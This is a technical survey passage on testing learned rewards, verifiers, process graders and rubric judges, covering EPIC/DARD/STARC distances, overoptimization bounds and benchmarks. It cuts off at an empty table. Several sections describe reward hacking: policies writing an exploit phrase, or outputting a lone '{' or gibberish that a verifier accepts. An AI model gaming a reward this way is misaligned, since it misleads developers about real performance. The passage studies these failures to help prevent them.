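The four learned rewards keep the same order whichever transitions the tester uses, and that order separates the two that work from the two that fail. The researchers designed the Mirage reward to break the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot on the other side of the wall from the agent, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and an expert never goes there, so Mirage looks better than any learned reward when tested on either one's transitions. Its flaw shows up when the tester mixes random and expert steps, because the expert steps take the agent around the wall and the random ones make it stray.

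EPIC is also fast to compute. On a simpler task, a full set of comparisons took less than two hours and a rougher version took 17 seconds, while another method, which searched for the closest equivalent reward, took 31 hours.

### DARD: leave out impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form draws S and S′ independently, so it includes the reward for moving between any two states, even if no action connects them. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since a move that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward was never trained on such moves. Its score for a household robot that teleports across a room is arbitrary, and EPIC uses that score when it computes the distance.

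Their replacement, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), has the same two steps but uses a model of the environment to choose the transitions. It draws S′ from the states an action could reach from s, and the state after s′ from those an action could reach from s′. The table shows results for a simulated robot arm, using transitions from random actions. Training on the true reward gave a return of 82.4.

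| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on possible moves, random on impossible ones | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

By EPIC distance, the reward learned from preferences is slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels, although the policy trained on it earned less than half as much. DARD ranks the two correctly, but a difference of only 0.014 gives little warning of a 50-point drop. DARD also works badly when neighboring states have almost the same reward, because it then compares mostly noise. This happens with small time steps and a reward based on distance to the goal. DARD also lacks EPIC's robustness to a changed environment, so it suits physical systems whose laws don't change.

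### STARC: bounds from above and below

Skalse and colleagues criticize both methods. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the individual rewards, but a developer wants to know what share of the achievable return a policy loses. In the robot example, the returns of the best and worst policies differ by 10 under both the true reward and its shaped copy. But the copy's root-mean-square size is ten times larger, so EPIC's bound is ten times looser when the copy is treated as the true reward.

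EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. Suppose the robot's attempts to reach the dock succeed half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for either outcome. The policy controls the attempt but not its outcome, so both rewards produce the same ranking. One of DARD's terms can still include impossible transitions, so DARD may also give a positive distance to two rewards that agree on every possible transition. Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound for DARD.

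STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that avoids these problems by working within one environment. One version replaces each reward by

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the states that action a can lead to, and V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. For a robot that moves at random, V is 5 in both states under the true reward, and 5 and −5 under the shaped copy. Both rewards again become +0.5 and −0.5. STARC then divides each reward by its overall size and measures the distance d between the results.

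The main theorems bound the worst loss from replacing one policy with another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. Measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns, this worst-case regret lies between L·d and U·d, where d is the STARC distance between the two rewards and L and U are positive constants for the environment. The regret is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other distance that bounds regret from above and below in this way can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

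STARC's bounds apply to any pair of policies, whereas EPIC's original bound applies only to optimal ones. This matters because training rarely reaches an optimal policy. Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the policy does, all policies are equally good, so even optimizing a reversed reward on states causes no regret. STARC can give a lower bound because it doesn't use a single number for all environments.

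The theorems establish only that L and U exist. If they are far apart, the same distance could mean a small loss or a severe one. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, a modest improvement over 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are much rougher in large environments. When the researchers estimated distances from sampled transitions for a robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 instead of 0, a random reward at 1.38, and the reversed reward at 1.71. The order was correct, but the copy's distance alone would not have shown that it was equivalent to the true reward.

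### Low error on the data, high regret after training

Mirage shows what can go wrong when the tester's transitions don't include the ones a trained policy will seek out. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) studies this problem for learned rewards in general. A reward can have low error on its training distribution and still produce a policy with high regret, because optimization moves the policy away from that distribution.

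A one-step task, such as writing a single response, shows why. Let ε be the learned reward's average absolute error on the training data. Suppose that no response is more than K times as probable under the truly best policy or the trained one as it is in the data. The average error on each policy's responses is then at most Kε, so the regret is at most 2Kε. A low enough ε therefore guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on K.

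Suppose the true reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives 2 to an exploit that makes up one in 10,000 responses in the data. The average error is only 0.0002, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward writes the exploit every time and gets a true reward of 0. K is 10,000, so the bound on regret is 4, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1 here. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be under 0.000005. A rarer exploit would require an even lower error, so no fixed test error is safe for every data distribution.

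A KL penalty limits K. If the learned rewards lie between 0 and M, the best policy under a penalty of strength β makes no response more than e^(M/β) times as probable as it was under the starting policy. The next table applies the formula to a starting policy that writes right and wrong answers about equally often and produces the exploit once in 10,000 responses.

| Penalty β | Right answers | Wrong answers | Exploit |
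|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0% | 81.5% |

The penalty works very well with β at 0.2, but at 0.1 the policy ends up worse than the one it started from. Someone who knew about the exploit could choose β accordingly, but they could also fix the reward. The penalty also doesn't stop the policy from exploiting errors that are already common in the starting policy's responses, since it doesn't have to move far to do so.

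If the rewards have no maximum, even a tight limit on KL divergence may not help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than the starting policy. For example, suppose the starting policy produces a certain response once in 100 million draws, and the reward function wrongly gives it 10,000. A policy that produces this response 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the starting policy, raises the average reward by about 100 at a KL divergence of only 0.13. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.5.

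With light-tailed errors, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. These results are reassuring about the penalty in principle, but overoptimization in language models shows that real errors can still do harm at the penalty strengths developers use.

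### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward

When no true reward is available for comparison, a developer can still test a finished reward by training a new policy on it. This test is useful because many methods train the reward and a policy together, in repeated rounds of comparisons, so a good policy at the end doesn't show that the final reward is good. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as with the true reward. New policies trained on those rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

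In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested learned rewards by freezing each one, training a randomly initialized policy on it, and measuring the new policy's true return. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policies for longer improved them but made the new policies worse.

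The researchers hypothesize that a stronger original policy performs well nearly all the time, so the comparisons contain little poor behavior and the reward model doesn't learn how to guide an untrained policy. The comparisons from the longest runs support this, since they were concentrated at high true rewards. In a simpler grid environment, longer training caused no significant increase in failures.

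The grid environment did give an example of a bad reward. The agent should stay in one of two rooms, and the original policies rarely left it, so the reward model had little data on the other room and sometimes gave high scores there by accident. Some new policies pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models, each trained on a different sample of the data, lowered these mistaken scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original one. The original policies performed about the same with one reward model or five, so testing only those policies would have hidden the benefit of averaging.

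Both environments are simple, and the labels were synthetic rather than human. A more recent repetition, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), gave better results. It uses feedback to correct a flawed reward and then trains new policies on the corrected reward. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, the new policies were near-optimal. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends using the same number of steps, which avoids the problem but leaves the flaw in the reward.

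Language model developers run a version of this test whenever they train a new policy on a downloaded reward model. *RewardBench 2* reported poor PPO results when the policy and reward model came from different lineages. Those results are failures of this kind, although their cause may be different.

### Why these distances are rare for language models

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a reference reward to compare the learned reward with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances when a dataset contains true rewards, but most language tasks have none. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing candidates with a substitute trained on a large set of human labels. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a candidate's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the true reward, which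 is usually unknown.

Coverage is a worse problem. Suppose the data distribution gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half. A policy that always writes this response has a K of 2^100, or about 10^30, which makes the bound useless at any achievable error.

The main advantage of these distances also disappears when a reward model scores only complete responses. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, treat a response as a single action with no later steps. Potential shaping can then only add the same number to every response to a given prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes it, and the rest of EPIC is an ordinary correlation. Suppose the true rewards for two responses are 1 and 0 on each of two prompts, and a reward model gives 102 and 101 on the first prompt and 3 and 2 on the second. The raw correlation is 0.01, but after subtracting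 the averages it is 1. A developer with a trusted gold reward can do this calculation in minutes. If the model scores partial responses, shaping matters again, but EPIC's independent draws would pair the beginning of one text with an unrelated continuation, the same problem as in Wulfe and colleagues' example of the teleporting robot.

Patel and colleagues ran one of the few studies that apply such a distance to language models. They trained models to be less toxic, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to infer that reward from the models' outputs. They could measure the distance between the inferred and true rewards, using a measure based on STARC, only because they had chosen the true reward. They report that focusing on the pairs that the inferred reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally brought it closer to the classifier than standard methods did.

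Most other recent uses are in robotics. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) had no true reward to compare against, so it used human labels of whether a simulated robot had reached its goal. EPIC distance to these labels correlated well with the trained policy's performance. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC distance as the loss for training a reward, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when the data contain few of the possible transitions.

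The newest and least encouraging result comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), in which a reward's distance from the benchmark's own reward hardly predicted whether it produced a better policy. Language models wrote reward code for simulated robots and revised it after seeing how the trained policies behaved. On ten manipulation tasks, the rewards from three of the four methods had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four others, and it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 on individual tasks. Repeated revision improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's.

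This doesn't contradict the theorems. Distances of 0.2 are too large for EPIC's bound to rule anything out, and the comparison used only transitions from competent policies, the kind of narrow coverage that hid Mirage. The policies also trained for a limited number of steps, which favored rewards that were easier to learn from. EPIC ignores shaping because it doesn't change the best policy, but shaping can change how quickly a policy learns. In one of Wulfe and colleagues' environments, training on a shaped copy at distance zero from the true reward led to a return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for training on the true reward.

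## How are verifiers, rubrics and step-by-step graders tested?

The basic test of a verifier compares its verdicts with trusted labels to measure two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Step-by-step graders and rubrics need more complex tests because their final scores combine many smaller judgments.

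### What a verifier's mistakes do to training

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 10% of them right. Its verifier accepts 5% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones. It therefore accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted answers are wrong. With the same verifier, that share would be about 5% if the policy were right half the time, and about 85% if the policy were right 1% of the time.

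A developer who trains the policy to imitate its accepted answers would therefore use a dataset that is one-third wrong. Reinforcement learning is more forgiving. A right answer earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one earns 0.05, so the updates still favor right answers. Gupta and Joshi measure the strength of the signal by this gap,

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate),

which is 0.85 here. If the errors are random, theory predicts that learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J is zero and goes backwards when J is negative. Experiments on code generation agree.

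False negatives and false positives do different damage. Take a GRPO group of eight responses with one right answer. If the verifier rejects all eight, the rewards are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If it rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one, the wrong answer gets a weight of +2.65 and the right one gets −0.38, so training pushes the policy toward the mistake. In the code-generation experiments, a policy trained with a clean reward scored 20.8. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

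J does not distinguish random errors from exploitable ones. Suppose the 5% of wrong answers that the verifier accepts all contain the same phrase, as with the planted "python" fault, and the verifier accepts any answer containing it. A policy that always writes the phrase gets an average reward of 1.0, more than the 0.90 it would get by always being right.

### Programs that reject right answers

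Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on mathematics answers labeled by GPT-4o, whose labels agreed well with human ones (kappa of 0.93). More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right (precision), but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers (recall). Recall fell to 78% on the hardest dataset, and one verifier's recall was 47% on general science questions.

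Recall also fell as the model that wrote the answers got stronger. Stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which are harder for a program to match. A verifier that works well at the start of a project may therefore hinder training later, once the policy has improved.

The high precision may not hold for a policy that is right less often. Suppose 80% of the test answers are right, and a verifier has 99% precision and 86% recall. It therefore accepts about 3.5% of wrong answers. With a policy that is right 10% of the time, the same error rates would make 27% of the accepted answers wrong. A developer should ask for the share of right answers the verifier rejects and the share of wrong answers it accepts, which don't change with the mix of right and wrong answers.

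*TinyV* (2025) traces most false negatives to ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in that study were correct. A small language model rechecked every answer the program had rejected, and correcting these errors raised the trained policy's average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Researchers can find a verifier's false negatives without labeling any responses. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that keep their mathematical meaning, so every rejection is a mistake. Four verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so readers can't tell how accurate the reward was if a paper names only the library.

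Xin also found a false positive in a verifier that allowed a small relative error. The verifier accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. A test set could easily miss this if all its problems had small answers.

### Language models that accept wrong answers

Language models recognize more ways of writing an answer than rule-based checkers do, but many of them also accept wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based checker with a language model on 500 answers to MATH-500 problems. The rule-based checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as the equivalent fraction 448/15625. The language model made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives, including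 a response with empty answer boxes.

The paper reports the language model's errors, 16.2% and 33.6%, as shares of all 500 answers. The model was therefore wrong on 249 answers, about as many as if it had guessed by coin flip. Treating the two percentages as error rates would give a J of 0.50, but even in the most favorable case, with about 205 right answers among the 500, J would be 0.04. Readers of a published error rate should therefore check what it is a share of.

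*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a shared test for verifiers that have a reference answer. Its 1,000 questions come from 41 sources and are divided equally among four answer types: numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice answers and short texts. Each question has one right and one wrong response, and at least two people checked every response.

A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five strong language models split three to two. Only 291 of these responses are correct, because the larger models more often accepted a wrong answer than rejected a correct one. The last row of the table shows a verifier that rejects every response.

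| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (specialized) | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| Reject everything | 50.0 | 70.9 |

The rule-based checker scored 67% on the balanced test, which would mean a recall of about 34% if it made no false positives. It did much better on numbers (85.6%) than on multiple-choice answers and short texts, where it scored barely above 50%. On the hard version, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B scored hardly better than a verifier that rejects every answer, and such a verifier would be useless for training.

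The hard scores aren't a fair comparison of all the models either. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B were among the five models whose disagreement was used to select the items. When five models split three to two, at most three are right, so the average of the five on this test can hardly exceed 60%, a limit that doesn't apply to the other verifiers.

Another benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (2025), covers several domains. Gupta and Joshi report that specialized verifiers were more accurate on it than general language models but missed valid variants of the right answer.

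### Does a more accurate verifier train a better policy?

Yan and colleagues also trained policies with judges of different accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, policies ended up worse than they started when the judge was at most 81% accurate, and improved when it was at least 92% accurate. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 81% corresponds to 0.62. Random errors at that level should only slow learning, so the decline suggests that the weaker judges' errors followed patterns that training could reinforce.

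Huang and colleagues show that a more accurate verifier can also lead to worse training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. In their combined verifiers, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model reviewed only the answers that the rules had rejected. This corrects some false negatives, but every false positive from the small model becomes a false positive of the whole system.

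| Verifier | Small model's precision | Small model's recall | Policy's best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | | | 55.0 |
| Rules, then an untuned model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same model tuned for verification | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The tuned model was better on both static measures, but the policy trained with it did worse. After about 450 training steps, the policy began to output a lone symbol such as "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The measured reward jumped, the reward assigned by GPT-4o fell, and training collapsed. The best score in the table comes from before the collapse.

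The tuned model accepted 35% of wrong answers with a misleading opening, so a direct search for exploits would have raised doubts about it. But the untuned model also accepted about a fifth of them, and the policy trained with it never learned to exploit this. The researchers suspect their policies weren't strong enough to find the flaw. A third verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without reasoning in words first. It resisted almost all the exploits, and the reward it gave in training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Each of these results comes from very few training runs.

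Programming tasks have similar problems, except that unit tests usually err by accepting faulty programs.

### Finding the first wrong step

A test of a process reward model must show whether the model finds where the reasoning goes wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench* to test this, using 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts marked the earliest mistake. The grader has to identify that step or classify the whole solution as correct. In the train example, it should identify the third step of Response 2 and find no mistake in Response 1.

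Only the earliest mistake counts because later steps are hard to label. Once a solution contains a wrong number, a later step can use that number in a valid calculation and still give a wrong result.

The benchmark measures accuracy separately on flawed and correct solutions, then combines the two with a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × a_flawed × a_correct / (a_flawed + a_correct).

A grader that finds the first mistake in 60% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of correct ones scores 0.72. One that passes every solution scores zero, however many are correct.

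In the original paper, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9, while the paper's own process reward model, trained on human step labels, scored 56.5. About a month later, the same team's 72-billion-parameter process reward model reached 78.3. Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since, so these scores are mainly useful as history. They show that a general model could be better at finding mistakes than a model trained only for that task.

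*PRMBench* (2025), by Song, Su and colleagues, tests which kinds of mistake a grader misses. The researchers took correct solutions and used a language model to add errors of known types, such as a redundant step, circular reasoning, a contradiction with an earlier step or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and more than 83,000 step labels. The best model in the paper scored 68.8, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

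Redundant steps can inflate a policy's reward during training. Pan and colleagues write the objective for step-level rewards as the sum of the scores for all steps. If each valid step earned one point, a policy could double its reward by splitting three steps into six. A grader that checks only for false statements would not penalize the extra steps.

A tester who plants errors knows exactly what is wrong, but a policy's own errors may look different. The tests also depend on accurate labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large set of human step labels that many developers train on. PRMBench took its starting solutions from the same set.

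Neither benchmark shows how a grader behaves when a policy optimizes against it, and results from such training are discouraging. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on grade-school mathematics when it was trained with a process reward model that scored whole solutions. In another, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, which means that much of the gain had come from wording. One method avoided the problem by using the process reward model only when every response in a group had a wrong final answer.

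### Does the rubric contain the right criteria?

A rubric can fail because its criteria are wrong or because the judge applies them wrongly. A tester can separate the two by giving the same judge different rubrics and changing nothing else. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,147 preference pairs. Experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Each judge then compared the responses without a rubric, using a rubric it had written itself, and using the experts' rubric.

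| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The judges' accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with the experts' criteria than with their own. Neither better models nor more computation closed the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash got 75.4% with just two of the experts' criteria, far more than with a full rubric of its own.

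In one prompt, the user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric gives credit for asking for the rate. The model's rubric leaves this out and checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% and calculates a total scores higher. On safety prompts, the models often left out a criterion for refusing, and accuracy with their own rubrics was mostly between 25% and 40%.

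The researchers also matched the models' criteria with the experts'. The five methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched none of the experts'. The second range is high partly because some methods produced long rubrics. Most expert rubrics have four to six criteria, but three of the methods produced 13 to 15 per rubric, so most of those would probably have no match even if they covered everything the experts wanted. An extra criterion may be reasonable, but it can still outweigh an important one.

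Judges score low without a rubric partly because the researchers looked for pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges that rely on appearance can therefore fall below chance. On more ordinary pairs, a judge's own rubric can lower its accuracy. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it used rubrics it had written. In a sample of the failures, the most common faults were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were too rigid or didn't fit the responses (24.1%). A rubric written from the prompt alone can't account for differences that appear only in the responses.

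The choice of criteria also affects training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, while those trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0.

### Does the judge apply the criteria correctly?

The judges in Zhang and colleagues' test were wrong on at least 15% of pairs even when given the experts' rubrics. Some of these pairs may have no clear winner. In others, the judge found that a response failed an essential criterion but still chose it because its explanation was better.

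HealthBench tests more directly how well a judge applies criteria. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built it from 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a response meets each criterion. To check this grader, the researchers compared its decisions with physicians' decisions on the same criteria. They used a macro F1 score, which averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71. In five of the seven themes, it agreed with the physicians better than the average physician agreed with the others.

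This is good evidence that the grader can replace a typical physician for this task, but a score of 0.71 means that many of its verdicts differ from the physicians'. Physicians often disagree with each other, so the comparison can't show who was right. The comparison used 34 general criteria that several physicians had agreed on, such as whether a response recommends emergency care when needed. Most of the benchmark's roughly 48,000 criteria each apply to a single conversation, and the grader could be better or worse at those.

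Other judges do much worse. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies from 56% to 85% for 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, weighting met and unmet criteria equally. Most rubric judges also give credit too easily. Measured against a panel of stronger models, one weak judge had a false positive rate of 19.8% on science rubrics and a false negative rate of 4.4%.

A training experiment in the same survey shows why both tests are necessary. When a policy was trained on medical rubrics with a weak judge, the share of its newly credited criteria that it hadn't met grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, this share didn't grow, but judges that compared the trained and original policies' responses without a rubric still preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had fixed the errors in applying the rubric, but the criteria still left out much of what makes a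 response good.

### How combining the criteria changes the ranking

A developer also has to combine the verdicts on separate criteria into one reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that equal weights don't give the criteria equal influence. Their judge scores each criterion as the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". Scores for met and unmet criteria are typically further apart when the judge is more confident, so criteria that are easy to judge count for more.

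Suppose the judge is very sure about a friendly tone but less sure about the arithmetic in two responses to the train question.

| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right time | +3 | −3 |
| Converts minutes to hours | +3 | −3 |
| Has a friendly tone | −10 | +10 |
| Criteria met | 2 | 1 |
| Average score | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| Average with scores limited to between −3 and +3 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

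Every verdict is correct, but the average favors the response that meets fewer criteria. Rescaling the scores so that meeting any criterion adds the same amount on average is meant to fix this, but it can make rankings less accurate. In a test that used the true labels to rescale, the share of response groups that a Mistral judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. If a judge's scores for a criterion barely differ between responses that meet it and responses that don't, rescaling amplifies mostly noise.

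Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores, as in the last row of the table. For each group of responses, they split all the scores into a low and a high cluster and use the clusters' medians as the limits. The next table shows the share of groups ranked entirely correctly with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B.

| How the scores are combined | PointRubric | RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 84.9% | 37.0% |
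| Number of "yes" verdicts | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Average probability of "yes" | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Average of limited scores | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Counting "yes" verdicts does badly because it produces many ties, and a tie between two responses of different quality counts as an error. Counting is still the simplest way to use a rubric, and it would be the best if the judge never made mistakes.

The researchers also tried weighting the criteria by their official importance. This lowered the share of correctly ranked groups in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two. They conclude that importance weights are unreliable, but the ranking they treat as correct counts every criterion equally. Weights that count the right time more than a friendly tone will sometimes contradict that ranking even when they match what users want. Testing the weights fairly would require people to rank whole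 responses.

Finally, the researchers trained a Mistral model on writing prompts with GRPO, changing only how they combined the scores. The model scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with limited scores. These differences were much larger than the variation between three training runs. Better ranking may not fully explain them, since the same judge's rankings on PointRubric had improved by only half a point. Limiting the scores also changes the gaps between rewards, which determine the weights in GRPO.

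## How are the tests extended to new kinds of task, to agents and to training environments?

Most of the tests so far score a short response to a general prompt, and a tester has to rebuild much of such a test when the task changes. Suppose the user in the train example, instead of asking for an arrival time, asks an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser) to buy a ticket for a train that arrives before 16:30. The tester now needs prompts that describe tasks on a working website. The typical mistakes are different, since an agent can choose the right train and never pay, or pay twice. The true label depends on whether the booking exists, so the tester can't get it from a stored answer such as "16:15". The signal also has to score a trajectory, the full record of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions, instead of a piece of text.

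Some new tasks change only part of this list. Two benchmarks from 2026 still compare written responses, but one changes who decides which is right and the other changes how long they are.

### Answers that depend on the user

A reward model usually sees only a prompt and a response, so it ranks responses the same way for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it can rank them for a particular person. The 2,830 questions about entertainment, lifestyle and society come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that records each person's earlier questions and lists about five points the person wants an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash was given this list when it wrote the chosen response, and was told to avoid the listed points when it wrote the rejected one.

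Five people then rated the responses from 1 to 5. On the personal points, the chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The researchers conclude that the two responses differ only in how well they suit the user, but the ratings also show a smaller difference in general quality. In every subject area, helpfulness averaged at least 4.89 for the chosen responses and at most 4.55 for the rejected ones. A reward model could use that difference to pick the chosen response without using any information about the user.

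In the main test, the reward models receive no information about the user. The best one, Gemini 3 Flash, still picked the chosen response in 72–76% of pairs, depending on the subject, though it had also written both responses. Ma and colleagues attribute scores above 50% to an overlap between what one person wants and what most people like. If so, these scores mostly measure general taste. Accuracy fell when the researchers added the person's earlier questions to the prompt. It recovered, and often rose above the original score, when a separately trained model first used those questions to guess the person's list. The change in accuracy when a reward model receives information about the user is therefore a better test of personalization than the accuracy itself.

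The researchers also checked whether the benchmark predicts results. Six reward models each selected among 16 responses from a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, and each then served as the reward for training that policy with PPO. A judge with access to the person's list graded the outputs. To compare the order of the six reward models on the benchmark with their order by outcome, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation,

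ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a reward model's two ranks and n is the number of reward models. It was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO.

Both correlations are very weak. A benchmark that ordered six reward models at random would reach a correlation of 0.26 or more about a third of the time, and 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Two older sets of personalized pairs had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, but this study is too small to show that the new benchmark is better.

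Ma and colleagues nevertheless call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. They defend the rankings on the grounds that each accuracy is measured on roughly a thousand pairs. That makes the six accuracies precise, but the correlation is still uncertain, mainly because it is calculated from only six reward models.

### Long research reports

Deep research systems search the web in many steps and combine what they find into a report, typically of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 such reports from 19 families of models, arranged into 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. The reports in each pair or group answer the same research question.

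Comparing thousands of these reports would take experts a long time, so the labels come mainly from language models acting as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini scored each report with rubrics from the benchmark that supplied the question. Experts who had or were studying for a doctorate then removed the groups on which their own assessment completely contradicted the judge's, so a label would have stayed if the expert only partly disagreed with it.

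The researchers controlled length more strictly than most earlier benchmarks. After they removed web addresses, the reports in a group differed in length by at most 10%, and the rejected reports are sometimes longer. They also left out groups in which the best and worst scores were far apart, because those would be too easy.

| Model | Better of two | Best of three | Best of four | All four in order |
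|---|---|---|---|---|
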